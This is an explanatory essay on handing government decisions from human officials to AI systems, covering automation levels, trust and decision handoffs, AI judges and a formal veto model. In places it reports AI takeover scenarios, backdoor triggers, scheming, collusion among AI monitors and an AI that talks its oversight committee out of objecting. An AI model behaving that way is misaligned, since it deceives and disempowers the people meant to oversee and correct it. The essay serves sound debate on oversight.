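# Handing Governing Decisions to AI: How Much Risk Lies in the Last Step from Advice to Authority

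## What it means to hand a decision to an AI

Governments have long used computers to forecast tax receipts and sort applications, and officials now ask artificial intelligence (AI) systems to analyse problems, compare policies and recommend a course. A person normally still makes the decision. People who study AI disagree about how much risk it would add to let the system decide instead. Some argue that once officials trust a system's analysis and follow its advice, letting it decide adds little risk, because the advice already determines most of what happens. Others reply that it removes the last point at which a person can say no, that a society may be unable to undo it, and that it leaves nobody accountable for mistakes.

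The last step is the disputed move from an AI that advises a human decision-maker to an AI whose choice takes effect without a human decision. Two human powers are relevant to this step. A veto stops an AI's proposal before it takes effect, and revocation takes back decision authority already given to an AI.

### A ladder of roles

The best-known scale of machine authority comes from Sheridan and Verplank's (1978) *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how operators control remote undersea vehicles. Its ten levels run from a human who does everything to a computer that does everything. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) gave the levels their usual wording in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. At level 1 the human gets no help. At level 2 the computer offers a full set of alternatives, at level 3 a short list, at level 4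 a single suggestion, and at level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 the human has a limited time to veto before the computer acts. From level 7 upward the computer acts first. It must then inform the human at level 7, but does so only on request at level 8 and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the human.

For public decisions six roles are enough. Suppose a city faces a deficit and needs a budget by the end of June.

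| Role of the AI | Level | What happens to the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | none | The system forecasts revenue and finds a gap of $40 million. Officials write the budget. |
| Options | 2–3 | The system drafts three balanced budgets: one raises property tax, one closes libraries, one puts off road repairs. The council picks or amends. |
| Recommendation | 4–5 | The system proposes one budget, which takes effect if the council votes for it. |
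| Action unless vetoed | 6 | The system files a budget, which takes effect after fourteen days unless the council votes it down. |
| Action reported afterwards | 7 | The system adopts the budget and notifies the council the same day. |
| Action without report | 8–10 | The system adopts the budget and moves money during the year. Council members find out if they ask, or when they find a library locked. |

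The last step falls between "recommendation" and "action unless vetoed", and it changes what happens when people do nothing. A council may have the same fourteen days to read the same budget under either arrangement. If it is split or on holiday, it has no budget under the first and the AI's budget under the second. Further delegation removes the veto altogether. Even where a veto exists, it may be of little use because, as researchers at the University of York point out, people can override a system only where they have the time, knowledge and skills to do so.

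The scale concerns choosing and acting, so it has no level for analysis. Parasuraman and colleagues included analysis by dividing a task into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing and acting), each of which designers can automate to a different degree. A city could fully automate the first two and leave the third entirely to its council.

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to a single ladder because it assumes that every gain in automation reduces human control. He prefers separate scales for the two, and ranks the surgical robot high on both, since it lets a surgeon cut more precisely. The Boeing 737 MAX is his case of automation gone too far: its designers left an automatic flight-control system out of the manual and did not train pilots to override it. The objection seems right for the lower rungs. A council with a good budget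 simulator can try forty versions of a property tax in an afternoon, which gives it more control than it ever had with a paper ledger. But the last step depends on whether the choice needs a human decision to take effect, and using two scales does not change that.

Policy documents tend to use a different vocabulary, which *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) sets out. A human "in the loop" takes an active part in each decision. A human "on the loop" monitors a system that runs by itself and steps in when something goes wrong. Humans "in command" keep ultimate authority over the system's objectives. These terms overlap in use. The paper illustrates command with a researcher who approves, changes or rejects an AI's safety predictions in a clinical trial, but the same example would equally fit a human in the loop.

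### Formal and real authority

The ladder shows who has the right to decide, but in many organisations somebody else determines the outcome. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over what the organisation decides real authority. They note that shareholders have limited control over their board of directors, and that top executives may dominate the board but often rubber-stamp what the divisions send up to them. Similarly, a country's president controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions.

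A superior can always reverse a subordinate's decision, but she will hold back when he knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same things, because overruling him would risk a worse choice. His better information creates a gap between her right to decide and her actual control. The gap widens when she has too many matters to handle and little time to learn about any of them. Aghion and Tirole built this into a mathematical model of when a superior gains by giving away the right to decide.

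An AI adviser could easily become that well-informed subordinate. Suppose the city's system has beaten the finance department's forecasts five years running, and it now sends the council a 900-page budget three weeks before the deadline. The council has every reason to approve it, so the AI has real authority even though it only recommends on the ladder. The reverse can also happen. A city charter might give the AI the right to set the budget while the mayor's staff write its instructions and choose its data. The AI would then hold formal authority that the staff exercise in practice.

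In Aghion and Tirole's model, the superior defers only if the subordinate's aims are fairly close to hers. With an AI, this is the harder of the two conditions to check. Researchers call this closeness alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues what the people it acts for want.

### Handing off trust and handing off decisions

In March 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, offered a second pair of terms in a rough draft titled *Types of Handoff to AIs*. Trust-handoff means putting AI systems in a position to do decisive harm, so that people depend on their choosing not to. Decision-handoff means letting AI systems make decisions, either outright or because the humans who must approve them accept whatever the systems propose.

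Handoffs of trust and of decisions can both be small or large. A programmer who lets Anthropic's Claude Code write most of a codebase hands off a little trust, because the model could have planted security holes that the programmer would never notice. The same programmer hands off small decisions by accepting every suggestion that does not look insane after two seconds. Kokotajlo takes his large examples from the scenario *AI 2027*. The handoff of trust comes in September 2027, when thousands of copies of a system named Agent-4 help secure the network they run on while designing their own successor. If Agent-4 is disloyal, its makers have probably already lost, and perhaps everyone else has too. The handoff of decisions comes in another branch of the scenario, in July 2028, when a system that obeys a human Oversight Committee negotiates and carries out a treaty with its Chinese counterpart.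 The committee does not object, because each time it did so in the past, the system patiently persuaded its members that they were wrong.

Kokotajlo compares such a committee to a child king who trusts a Grand Vizier to manage the kingdom. The king's word is still law, but the vizier holds the real authority, so an outsider who wants to predict whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour, ban a new religion or reform its taxes should study the vizier's mind and mostly ignore the king's. A country could therefore complete a decision-handoff without changing any law, before it took the last step from advice to authority.

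The outsider's test cannot distinguish the vizier from the king if the vizier wants exactly what the king wants, because studying either of them gives the same forecast. It separates them only where they would choose differently, which is also where it matters most who decides.

Trust-handoff can happen without decision-handoff. In the branch of *AI 2027* where AI systems take over, the point of no return comes around September 2027, but chief executives and politicians keep arguing and issuing orders for several months afterwards, and the systems obey those orders. A city would be in a similar position on a smaller scale if an AI ran its payment systems and computer networks but had no say in its budget. The AI could wreck the city even though the council made every policy decision.

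Decision-handoff without trust-handoff is rarer. Other AIs and human monitors would have to watch the AI making the decisions so well that it could not seize control even if it tried, and Kokotajlo finds this hard to imagine for a whole society. It is easy enough on a small scale. For example, an AI that divides a capped road-repair fund while an auditor checks every payment makes real decisions but can do only limited damage.

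People can also reasonably trust a system and still keep decisions from it. Kokotajlo gives the example of a nonprofit board looking for a chief executive. One candidate is honest, would obey the board and would leave if dismissed, but has different values and a greater taste for risk. The board can trust this candidate and still be right not to appoint them.

Kokotajlo treats handing off trust and handing off decisions as matters of degree. People may trust one particular copy of one model, or a crowd of models from different companies that monitor one another and could do harm only by colluding. Decision-handoff ranges from a combat drone with no human involved to an AI that needs approval from people who have strong opinions and think hard. If those people think hard enough, they have not handed off the decision.

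One reader of the draft found trust-handoff hard to pin down. A company's employees could destroy it if they all acted together, the reader wrote, yet it would be odd to say that the shareholders had handed off trust. And unless someone specifies where the line is, nobody can show that a forecast of trust-handoff by a certain year was wrong. The reply under the draft was that the concepts are testable but hard to measure. The criticism counts against putting dates on a handoff, but it does less harm to the distinction, because whether an AI could ruin a city and whether it sets the city's policy are separate questions wherever the lines are drawn.

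A second reader suggested that a president who makes all his own decisions but bases them on an AI's briefings has in effect handed those decisions to the AI. The same may be true of the council that automates only the gathering and analysis of its figures.

### Steering and administration

An AI can be at the top of the ladder and still decide very little. Traffic lights, for example, change without a human decision, and nobody needs to be told. The dispute over the last step is mostly about steering, which means choosing the goals and main policies of a government or society, rather than administration, which means carrying them out.

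The Asilomar AI Principles, 23 principles that the Future of Life Institute published in 2017, rest on this division: humans should choose whether and how to delegate decisions, and the delegated decisions should serve objectives that humans have chosen. Conn (2017) uses a car to explain the principle in *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* Most people let a map application choose the route, and many would let the car drive, but they may not want it to choose the destination. The psychologist Joshua Greene gave her the example of a walking robot. Its operator does not decide where each foot lands, but has accepted that the robot will decide this as long as it does not conflict with a higher command.

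In the city's budget, dividing an agreed snow-clearing fund among districts by an agreed formula is administration, while choosing between libraries and police is steering. The two can be hard to separate. Whoever is told to "close the gap with the least harm to residents" must decide whether closing a clinic does more harm than raising a tax, and that is a choice of goals, even though the instruction sounds administrative. Greene saw the same difficulty in any system that behaves flexibly, and asked, "how do you delegate anything without delegating everything?" An employer who tells someone to solve a problem does not add that they must not break the law or spend all the company's money on it. Small decisions can also add up to large ones, since an AI that picks which roads to repair year after year ends up deciding which neighbourhoods decay.

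### From the governing machine to the present

On 28 December 1948 *Le Monde* printed a review of *Cybernetics*, the new book by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener. The reviewer was Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar, and *La machine à gouverner* (Triclot, 2010) calls his article the first account of cybernetics. Pièces et main d'œuvre, a French activist group, reprinted it in *Règne machinal* (2021). Dubarle noted that the new machines could produce decisions as well as knowledge, and he imagined a "machine à gouverner", or governing machine, a state apparatus that would cover the whole system of political decisions and make up for the failings of ordinary politicians. It would treat politics as a game and make the state the best-informed player, leaving everyone else to choose between near-immediate ruin and cooperation with the plan. He did not expect such a machine soon, because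 the rules of human affairs change as people react to results, and the Gallup poll had just misjudged President Truman's election. As far as he could tell, prediction could become stable enough only if the public was unaware of what skilled players were doing to it, or was willing to leave matters to one or a few leaders of the game.

Wiener answered in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). He thought the machine was far too crude to take control of humanity by itself, but feared that some person or group would use it to tighten their hold on everyone else. He also warned against letting a machine decide human conduct before people had examined the principles on which it acts. *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, sorted imagined machines of much greater ability into types. An oracle answers questions, a genie carries out a command and waits for the next one, and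 a sovereign acts in the world on an open-ended mandate. In the terms used above, the oracle advises, the genie administers and the sovereign steers. Bostrom thought even an oracle carried risks, because its answers could give great power to whoever controls it, which is close to what Wiener had feared.

By 2026 small handoffs were ordinary office practice, and Kokotajlo could draw his examples from writing software. He considers it plausible that companies and politicians will let AI systems automate AI research and will build them into the military while the evidence still can't rule out that the systems are scheming against their makers. He also expects handoff to become a heated political subject, and one exchange he foresees shows why the terms matter. A critic says that a company plans to hand everything to AI as soon as possible. The company replies that the AIs will stay in their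 data centres and that humans will make all the important decisions. Both can be right, because the critic is talking about trust and the company about decisions. Recent writers disagree about what to do. Kandikatla and Radeljić want humans to keep ultimate authority over objectives in public policy and defence, while Kokotajlo expects leaders to hand off trust too early and decisions too late.

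## The argument that the last step adds little risk, and the replies to it

The case that the last step adds little risk starts from what an AI adviser can already do. Take the city whose system forecasts revenue, writes the budget and recommends it to a council that has come to rely on it. The argument for letting the system adopt the budget itself goes like this:

1. An adviser that officials trust could already mislead them badly enough to do decisive harm.
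2. Officials mostly follow its advice.
3. The city has therefore already taken most of the risk of relying on the system.
4. Human approval costs time, and sometimes it replaces a good decision with a worse one.
5. Letting the system decide without approval therefore loses little, and may be an improvement.

Lines 1, 2 and 4 are empirical. Whether an adviser could mislead officials depends on how capable it is and how well they can check its work. The council's voting record shows how often officials follow the adviser's recommendations. Comparing the proposals the council changed with those it left alone could show whether approval makes decisions better or worse. Lines 3 and 5 are inferences, and each needs an unstated assumption. Line 3 assumes that an adviser can do about as much harm as a decision-maker can, and line 5 assumes that approval has no use except to stop bad proposals.

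The two empirical premises, that officials accept nearly all of the system's proposals and that they add errors, are also in tension. A council that accepts 98 of every 100 proposals can't be adding many errors, so the city would gain little except time by removing it. If the council does add many errors, it must be overruling the system often, and then the city has not yet taken the risk of following the system. Both premises can be true if officials rarely refuse and their refusals are mostly mistakes, but the case for the last step then depends on how many of those few refusals stopped a bad proposal.

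### Whether an adviser could already do decisive harm

Bad advice could plausibly be disastrous when officials have one adviser and no way to check it. Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the consequences of advanced AI, described such a case in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. A government that asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI, the company behind it, may get a rule that suits OpenAI, and will have trouble telling whether the advice is honest. Hidden instructions are a worse problem. A developer can train a model to behave normally until it receives a certain code word, and Shulman thought it very difficult to be sure, with the methods of the time, that another company's model had no such trigger. If an army relied on a model that had one, a single message could put the army's systems under the supplier's control.

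Shulman still wants governments to use AI advisers, and his remedy is to use several. Computer scientists on the left and on the right would each train a model to predict events accurately, then use interpretability techniques (methods for examining what goes on inside a model) to find out what it treats as true. Shulman expects their models to give the same answers, much as scientists of every religion agree about plate tectonics. Voters who can't follow the technical work could still see that rivals had reached the same result.

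One of the better replies to the argument is that a council can consult as many advisers as it likes, but only one budget takes effect. If three independent systems recommend the same cut, the council has better grounds for making it, and if they disagree, it knows what to examine more closely. One dishonest adviser can't easily mislead a council that works this way, so giving one system authority would add a risk that the city has not yet taken.

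The obvious reply is that AIs can share authority too. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), a pseudonymous utilitarian blogger, suggests in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that governments hand over power only if the leading models, say from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all converge on the same plan, with human and AI investigators watching for collusion. The blogger wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation. In *Chief Justice Robots*, a law article about AI judges, Volokh (2019) similarly would have courts choose several competing programs and settle questions of fact by a unanimous or supermajority vote among them. He borrows this from engineers, who sometimes give the same task to separately written programs in case one has a fault.

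These schemes would catch some errors, but disagreement, which is a useful warning when the systems only advise, becomes a deadlock when they decide. Someone must choose in advance how to resolve it. A criminal court could treat a split among its programs as reasonable doubt and acquit. A city whose three systems can't agree on a budget must keep last year's, go with the majority of the systems, or ask a person. If it asks a person, it has kept human judgment for the hardest cases and so hasn't taken the last step.

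A reader who commented on the essay at Forethought raised a different problem, which is that the companies and states that own AI systems can rewrite them completely. The reader argued that a few conspirators could therefore manipulate a whole parliament of models, and that whoever captured it would capture every institution at once. Bentham's Bulldog replied that AIs under a giant company's influence presumably wouldn't be virtuous, and the essay favours handing over only to virtuous ones. The reader answered that a company could make its AIs virtuous to encourage the handover and then seize control of them. This seems right, because a test of a model's character can't show what someone with access to the model will do to it later. That person could also corrupt an AI adviser, but rival advisers might contradict it, and officials who had kept the power to decide could stop listening to it.

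Shulman's remedy also relies on rivals checking one another, which is easy once everybody knows how to build these systems but harder early on. One company or country may then be far ahead, and it will be reluctant to hand over the model that gives it its bargaining power. Governments might have to make their first large decisions about AI with a single adviser that they can't inspect. The premise that an adviser could do decisive harm is strongest in that period, and so is the case for keeping a person between the advice and the result.

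### Whether officials follow the advice

Shulman gives reasons to expect that politicians would usually follow a credible AI adviser's recommendations. His main example in the 80,000 Hours interview is the COVID-19 pandemic. A local official in Wuhan had reason to play down the first cases, because officials who cause a panic can lose their jobs. If an AI trusted by the national leadership had told him to report them, he could have done so and cited the advice in his defense. An American president who wanted vaccines before an election could have learned which regulators were about to go home for the weekend without making a decision, and how the delay would hurt him. Once the public knows what a credible AI ("HonestGPT") recommends, a politician who ignores it and is wrong also looks much worse than one who guessed badly without such advice.

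The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, put to Shulman the sceptics' case that people often distrust sources with excellent records, and that politics is partly a contest for power in which one side may want the other's policy to fail. Shulman replied that leaders would not need to convince everyone. They could have their own allies build or audit their AI advisers, and most leaders want results. He thought that even if only 5 per cent of voters took such advice seriously, they could have an enormous effect as swing voters.

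This supports the premise that officials will follow advice, but Shulman does not say that they should let the adviser decide. In armies and police forces made up largely of machines, he wants the machines to refuse illegal orders and a large supermajority drawn from different factions to approve the principles they act on. His account does suggest how a veto could weaken without any change in the law. For example, a city charter may let a mayor reject the system's budget, but she is less free to do so if she expects it to lose her the next election.

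Bentham's Bulldog expects people to follow a lot of AI advice but ignore the most important parts. The essay's example is the suffering of wild animals, who make up almost all sentient beings. If AI systems advised drastic action to help them, governments would probably do nothing, just as people who conclude that eating meat is wrong rarely stop eating it. People also make the changes they mind least, so the moral errors left for an AI to point out will tend to be the ones they least want to correct.

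Bentham's Bulldog argues for letting AIs make most high-stakes decisions, but the essay's reasoning is hard to square with the view that the last step changes little. The essay favours a handover because it would change the decisions enormously. If officials followed the advice anyway, a handover would gain little except speed. An opponent can accept that the decisions would change enormously and oppose the handover for that reason. If people would refuse the AI's advice mainly where its morals differ from theirs, removing their veto would have its largest effects on those questions, and whether that is good depends on who is right about them.

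### An honest system with different values

An AI that gives honest advice could still be dangerous once it has authority. Kokotajlo's honest candidate for chief executive, in *Types of Handoff to AIs*, could still take the nonprofit in a direction its board never intended, or run risks that end in disaster years later. He quotes the saying "personnel is policy" and thinks the same could be true of an AI. Firm rules of honesty and obedience might keep it from ever seizing power, but if its long-term goals differed enough from people's, things could get steadily worse from their point of view once it made the decisions.

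This reply disputes the inference that the city has already taken most of the risk. Even if a city has thoroughly checked that its system would never deceive anyone, it may still not know whether the system gives libraries as much weight as the residents do.

Someone defending the argument can answer that an adviser with different values gives different advice. If the council has approved the system's budgets for years, the system's view of libraries has already shaped the city. The strength of this answer depends on the kind of advice. If the system hands over a single finished budget of 900 pages, the council can hardly separate the facts in it from the system's preferences, and moving from approval to automatic adoption changes little. But the system might instead report what each option would do. For example, closing two libraries saves $3 million and leaves 9,000 people without one in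 walking distance, while a small rise in property tax raises the same amount and costs the average household $40. An honest adviser can report this whatever its own preferences, and the council then decides how much a library is worth. If the system makes the decision, it has to supply that judgment itself, so the last step is a large one for this council.

Bentham's Bulldog instead argues that a difference in values may be a reason to hand decisions to AI. The essay says that human values will drift over the centuries anyway, and that trying to prevent this would be like an ancient Egyptian forcing every later society to share Egypt's beliefs. On this view, it would be better to let AIs that reflect carefully on morality guide the change. People also have reason to want what they would want if they knew more. For example, someone about to drink poison unknowingly has reason to put the glass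 down.

One reader asked an AI system to criticise the essay and posted the output under it at Forethought, including a fair point about the poison example. The drinker wants to stay alive throughout and is missing only a fact, whereas long moral reflection may change what a person wants. It is less clear that people today have reason to serve the wishes they would have after such reflection. Bentham's Bulldog thinks they do if there are moral truths to find, and would otherwise have the AIs work out a compromise among the moral theories people would reach on reflection.

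Either way, the AIs would need to know a good deal about what people value. Another reader doubted that the data for this exist. This reader had voted for Brexit and said that everyone who kept explaining why was wrong. The reader thought that even a superintelligence could not work out someone's values from a vote. But people make their values known partly by approving and refusing proposals. If a council stops voting on budgets, it removes an obstacle to the AI system but also stops telling the system what it got wrong.

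### What human approval costs

The premise that requiring human approval has drawbacks has the most support among writers on AI decision-makers. Bentham's Bulldog gives three reasons to think that AIs will eventually make better decisions than people. The first is virtue. Evolution shaped human character without regard to morality, whereas developers can aim for compassion and honesty from the start. The blogger already finds AI models more reasonable than most people on high-stakes questions, and would probably prefer the decisions of Anthropic's Claude to those of most presidents if Claude were coherent enough for the job. The second is competence, because a world with superintelligent machines will face problems that people may not be clever enough to solve, such as how to divide the resources of space without wasting them in competition. The third is speed, since some threats may require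 faster decisions than any person can make.

A human veto would then be a handicap. Bentham's Bulldog points out that giving an amateur a veto over the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves would not improve his play, and asks whether readers would prefer a wise superintelligence or a random president who consults one. This claim is about the long run, and Bentham's Bulldog accepts that people who consult AI will do best for a period, as teams of humans and chess engines once beat engines alone. The essay also sets conditions for a handover: the AIs must be aligned, good at philosophy, consistent in what they want, willing to revise their values, far more intelligent than people before they take over most decisions, and tested on lower-stakes work such as running a company.

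The chess comparison ignores two differences between chess and government. Carlsen and the amateur agree that the aim is to win, and a bad veto soon leads to a loss that both can see. Councillors who refuse to close a library may understand the city's finances much less well than the system does and still know better whether residents would rather pay the tax, and no final score will show whether they were right. The harm a veto does also depends on how often and how badly people use it, and the comparison assumes an amateur who interferes all the time. One who objected only when Carlsen seemed to be giving away his queen would occasionally block a brilliant sacrifice but otherwise do little damage.

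Volokh, a law professor, is more worried about prejudice. Human judges may favour good-looking litigants, lawyers who are their friends, or lawyers who gave money to their election campaigns. He would test whether a program could do better by comparing it with, say, ten average practitioners on ten tasks. A panel of experts would score the results without knowing which were the program's, and the program would pass if it did at least as well as the average practitioner. If the program were being tested as a judge, the panel members would score each written opinion on whether it persuaded them.

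Suppose a program works as a judge's staff attorney, drafting opinions for the judge to sign, and judges almost never need to change its drafts. If it also passes the test, Volokh asks, why not promote it to judge? Law firms promote people this way. Partners check every brief an associate writes until they decide that his judgment is good enough and make him a partner. That one evaluation replaces all later checks.

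This comes close to the numbered argument, since it moves from a record of accepted advice to the claim that further checking is mostly a burden. But Volokh thinks people should judge a judge by the quality of the opinions, whoever or whatever wrote them. He does not say that the courts have already taken the risk by relying on AI drafts. He also describes safeguards. The promotion would need a constitutional amendment, businesses could first try the programs as arbitrators in disputes where both sides agree, and courts might replace the programs every three years and test each new version. He treats hacking as a serious danger. He writes that whether to delegate political offices to AI is "a story for another article".

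Even within the courts, his measure of success has a weakness. In the more advanced version of his staff attorney, the program writes an opinion for every plausible outcome and submits the one it rates most likely to persuade. If the judge then accepts nearly all the drafts, that is partly because the designers aimed for acceptance, so the record is weaker evidence that the decisions were right. Volokh replies that the test panel would consist of retired judges with decades of practice at resisting manipulation, and that nobody can reasonably ask for more than opinions such people accept. He concedes that this works less well when a case depends on predicting the effects of a new rule. If the panel members are poor forecasters, a program could win by making the same mistakes they do. Most government decisions depend on such forecasts, so the concession matters more for a cabinet than for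 a court.

How much harm delay does depends heavily on the decision. Kokotajlo thinks leaders will keep a "human in the loop" long after the humans have started mostly getting in the way. He describes a possible "worst of both worlds" period, in which AI systems run their own data centres and improve themselves, and so could take over if they tried, while officials still refuse to let them deal with problems they could solve much faster and better. This comes close to saying that the risk has been taken and only the benefits are missing. But he is not confident of the forecast, and he says such a period might make a lot of sense, for the reason he gives in the chief executive example. Debating a budget for fourteen days does a city almost no harm, but fourteen minutes may be too long when someone is attacking its computer network. Speed is therefore a good reason to automate the network's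 defence, but few choices about a society's goals have to be made in minutes.

### Vetoes that nobody uses

A council may have rejected no budget in ten years because the system proposes only what the council will accept, so its record doesn't show that it is useless. Volokh's drafting program similarly chooses each opinion to be acceptable to the reviewing judge, so a judge who never changes a word still influences every opinion. If the court dismisses the judge, the program's opinions have to be chosen to satisfy someone else. Volokh suggests the panel that tests the program every few years, but people would then check the program once per appointment instead of in every case.

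A defender of the last step can reply that this kind of discipline does little good. It rewards proposals that please the reviewers, which may not be the best ones. It does nothing against a system that can talk its reviewers into anything, as the one in *AI 2027* does with its Oversight Committee. And a system that wants exactly what the council wants does not need it. These are good points, but they don't cover systems whose aims differ somewhat from the council's and whose powers of persuasion are limited. An unused veto may do a lot to restrain those systems. The approval rate can't show which kind of system a city has, because the council's record would look the same whether its members had stopped reading the budgets or the system had learned what they would refuse. To find out, someone would have to mix bad proposals in with the good ones and count how many the council caught.

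### A chain of small steps

Volokh introduces the idea of an AI chief justice gradually, because he expects readers to resist it. He begins with software that interprets for witnesses who don't speak English. He then describes a program that writes briefs for lawyers, one that drafts opinions as the judge directs, and one that recommends the outcome. The program is then promoted from advising to deciding cases, after which it sits as a juror and finally develops the law itself. Each step looks modest compared with the one before, and a reader who welcomed the interpreter may be surprised that the steps lead to an AI chief justice.

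The danger in such a sequence is that people compare each arrangement only with the one just before it, so losses too small to matter at any one step are never counted. Volokh himself mentions one such loss. A legal system that relied on AI judges for long enough might run out of retired human judges and lawyers to evaluate them. He expects that scholars and activists would still know enough law to serve on the panels. But his answer to the worry about manipulation relied on evaluators with decades of experience on the bench. Scholars who had never tried a case would lack that experience, so their panels would be a weaker safeguard than the ones he relied on earlier in the sequence.

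A large change is not necessarily bad, and if every small step is an improvement, the whole may be one too. Bentham's Bulldog compares a gradual handover to the way each generation passes control of society to the next without deciding to. Bentham's Bulldog also predicts that even a slow process would include some deliberate choices, such as whether to give AIs control of the legal system, and that people could check the conditions then. Volokh's constitutional amendment would be one such occasion. But neither writer's checkpoint would catch a council that reads less of the budget every year, because this changes no law.

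If the last step adds little risk because the city took the risk earlier, people who find it unacceptable for an AI to govern should object earlier, when the council starts to rely on a single adviser that it can't check. The premises concern only how the risk is divided between relying on advice and giving up the decision, so the total could still be large.

Some of the argument's appeal comes from the different meanings of "trust". A council trusts its system in one sense when it relies on the revenue forecasts. In Kokotajlo's sense, it has handed off trust only if the system could ruin the city. Neither makes the system trustworthy. One commenter on *Types of Handoff to AIs* feared that people would treat a safe claim as proof of a bold one. They might say that handoff is inevitable, meaning only that AIs which ran the whole economy could seize power if they all coordinated, and then argue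 as if they had shown that some very risky handover must happen. The commenter preferred to ask how much oversight people have, how carefully they have designed the checks, and whether power rests with one AI or with many that compete. By that measure, removing a working human veto always adds some risk, and the amount depends on how well the veto worked.

### What a full handover would require

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, was the most exact of the commenters about what a handover needs. He listed three requirements for a full decision-handoff to be likely to go well. The AIs must be wise and competent even at open-ended tasks whose results people can hardly check, such as choosing an AI company's safety strategy. They must actually be trying to do what people want on those tasks. And they must not be seeking power for their own ends, or at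 least not much. Most writing about untrustworthy AI concerns power-seeking, but Greenblatt thinks the first two requirements may be the larger obstacles in practice.

His list shows why a system's good record as an adviser may not be evidence that it would govern well. The council came to trust the city's system because of its revenue forecasts, which could be checked against actual receipts every year. No such figure will show whether closing a clinic was wise. Five years of accurate forecasts are some evidence of the system's competence at forecasting, but very little evidence of how well or how sincerely it would choose between clinics and taxes.

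In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Greenblatt describes handing decisions to AIs by degrees. People could rely on AIs for some tasks while still controlling or checking their work on others, and could keep strategic choices until later systems were good enough to make them. In full deference, AIs would do virtually all the work of building safer successors, dealing with outside threats and making strategic decisions about both. Even then, he wants the systems to remain open to human correction, and he wants people to settle long-run questions, such as how Earth should be governed. His full deference therefore covers managing a dangerous period but not permanently choosing a society's goals.

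Greenblatt is also willing to accept a great deal of risk. Kokotajlo's rule of thumb is that people should hand off trust only to trustworthy AIs. Greenblatt objected that, if the alternatives are worse, it may well be right to hand off trust while there is still a serious chance that the systems are scheming. In his essay at Redwood Research, he argues that if AI developers are in a great rush and can't get more time, their best remaining strategy is probably to defer fully to AIs that are only slightly more capable than the job requires, although this "poses huge risks" and more time would be much better. He guesses that AIs that started out sufficiently aligned and wise would have a better than 90 per cent chance of managing the later dangers with about a month's lead. This figure doesn't estimate the safety of the whole plan, because it assumes a good start and the essay mostly sets aside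 the problem of scheming.

Kokotajlo replied by urging him not to give in. He wrote that people will probably hand off trust to untrustworthy AIs, but that this is no reason to treat doing so as reasonable. He also said that they did not disagree much. His own draft allows that a race towards superintelligence might come so close to a world war that putting AIs in charge of diplomacy and military strategy would be the best option left.

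This case for handing over can hold even if the last step adds a lot of risk, as long as the alternatives are worse. Whether they are worse depends heavily on how little time there is, as Greenblatt's own preference for more time shows. The reasoning applies to an AI company a few weeks ahead of a reckless rival, if its leaders have run out of other options. It is much harder to apply to ordinary government, where a council that doubts the budget its AI system proposes can usually keep last year's.

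## What formal models say about advice, veto and delegation

How much a council loses by letting its AI system adopt the budget depends on how often councillors understand a budget for themselves, how far the system's aims differ from theirs, how many good proposals they refuse, and how much harm delay does. Economists and computer scientists have built small mathematical models that represent each of these as a number. The numbers are illustrative, and no real government is so simple. But the algebra shows which quantity an argument about the step from advice to authority depends on, and people sometimes argue about a different one.

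### A council that sometimes understands the budget

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior and a subordinate must choose one of several projects that look alike until somebody investigates them. Here the superior is the council, the subordinate is the AI, and the projects are budgets. The council has probability E of working out what each budget would do, and the AI has an independent probability e of doing so. The council's best budget is worth B to it. The AI's favourite is that same budget with probability a, and is otherwise worth nothing to the council.

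A council with formal authority picks its own favourite when it is informed, and when it isn't, it approves whatever the AI proposes. It can expect E·B + (1−E)·e·a·B. If it delegates, the AI chooses whenever the AI is informed, and the council's knowledge helps only when the AI has none. It can then expect e·a·B + (1−e)·E·B. Subtracting one from the other gives the cost of delegation:

E × e × (1 − a) × B

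The right to decide matters only when the council and the AI both understand the budget but want different ones. Suppose the council understands one budget in ten (E = 0.1), the AI understands nine in ten (e = 0.9), they agree 95 per cent of the time (a = 0.95) and B is 1. The council's expected payoff is 0.8695 if it keeps the decision and 0.865 if it delegates. Delegation therefore lowers its expected payoff by 0.0045, or about half of one per cent.

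This is the best formal support for the view that the last step adds little risk, but the basic model assumes that the worst possible outcome is a budget worth nothing, and critics of the last step would reject that assumption. Aghion and Tirole say in a footnote that an agent with full authority might sometimes impose very bad decisions, and that a superior might rule out full delegation for that reason.

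Suppose, then, that whenever the two disagree, the AI's favourite budget costs the council L. A council that approves budgets unread already faces an expected loss of (1−E)·e·(1−a)·L. Delegation raises this to e·(1−a)·L, because the council no longer stops the bad budgets that it happens to understand. The increase is E·e·(1−a)·L. Dividing the increase by the loss the council had already accepted makes e, a and L cancel out:

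extra loss ÷ loss already accepted = E ÷ (1 − E)

The last step adds one ninth to the risk when E is 0.1, doubles it when E is 0.5, and makes it ten times as large when E is 0.9. If L is 10, for example, a council that understands one budget in ten has already accepted an expected loss of 0.405, and delegation adds 0.045. A city has therefore "already taken most of the risk" if E is below 0.5, meaning that councillors understand fewer than half of the bad budgets that reach them, however well or badly the AI's aims match theirs.

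A sensible council, however, approves an unread budget only if the expected gain is at least as large as the expected loss, or a·B ≥ (1−a)·L. If a is 0.95, L can be at most 19 times B. If the possible loss is larger than that, the council should refuse every budget it hasn't understood. It would then have accepted no loss from bad budgets, and delegation would expose it to the whole loss for the first time. The argument therefore works when the stakes are moderate or when the council approves budgets it should refuse.

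An uninformed council can also withhold approval until it sees evidence that a proposal won't do serious harm. In an example in Aghion and Tirole's paper, one project would do real harm and the subordinate can prove which ones would not, so the superior can refuse to sign until he has ruled out the harmful one. A councillor who can't follow a 900-page budget can likewise demand evidence that the city will still be able to pay its staff.

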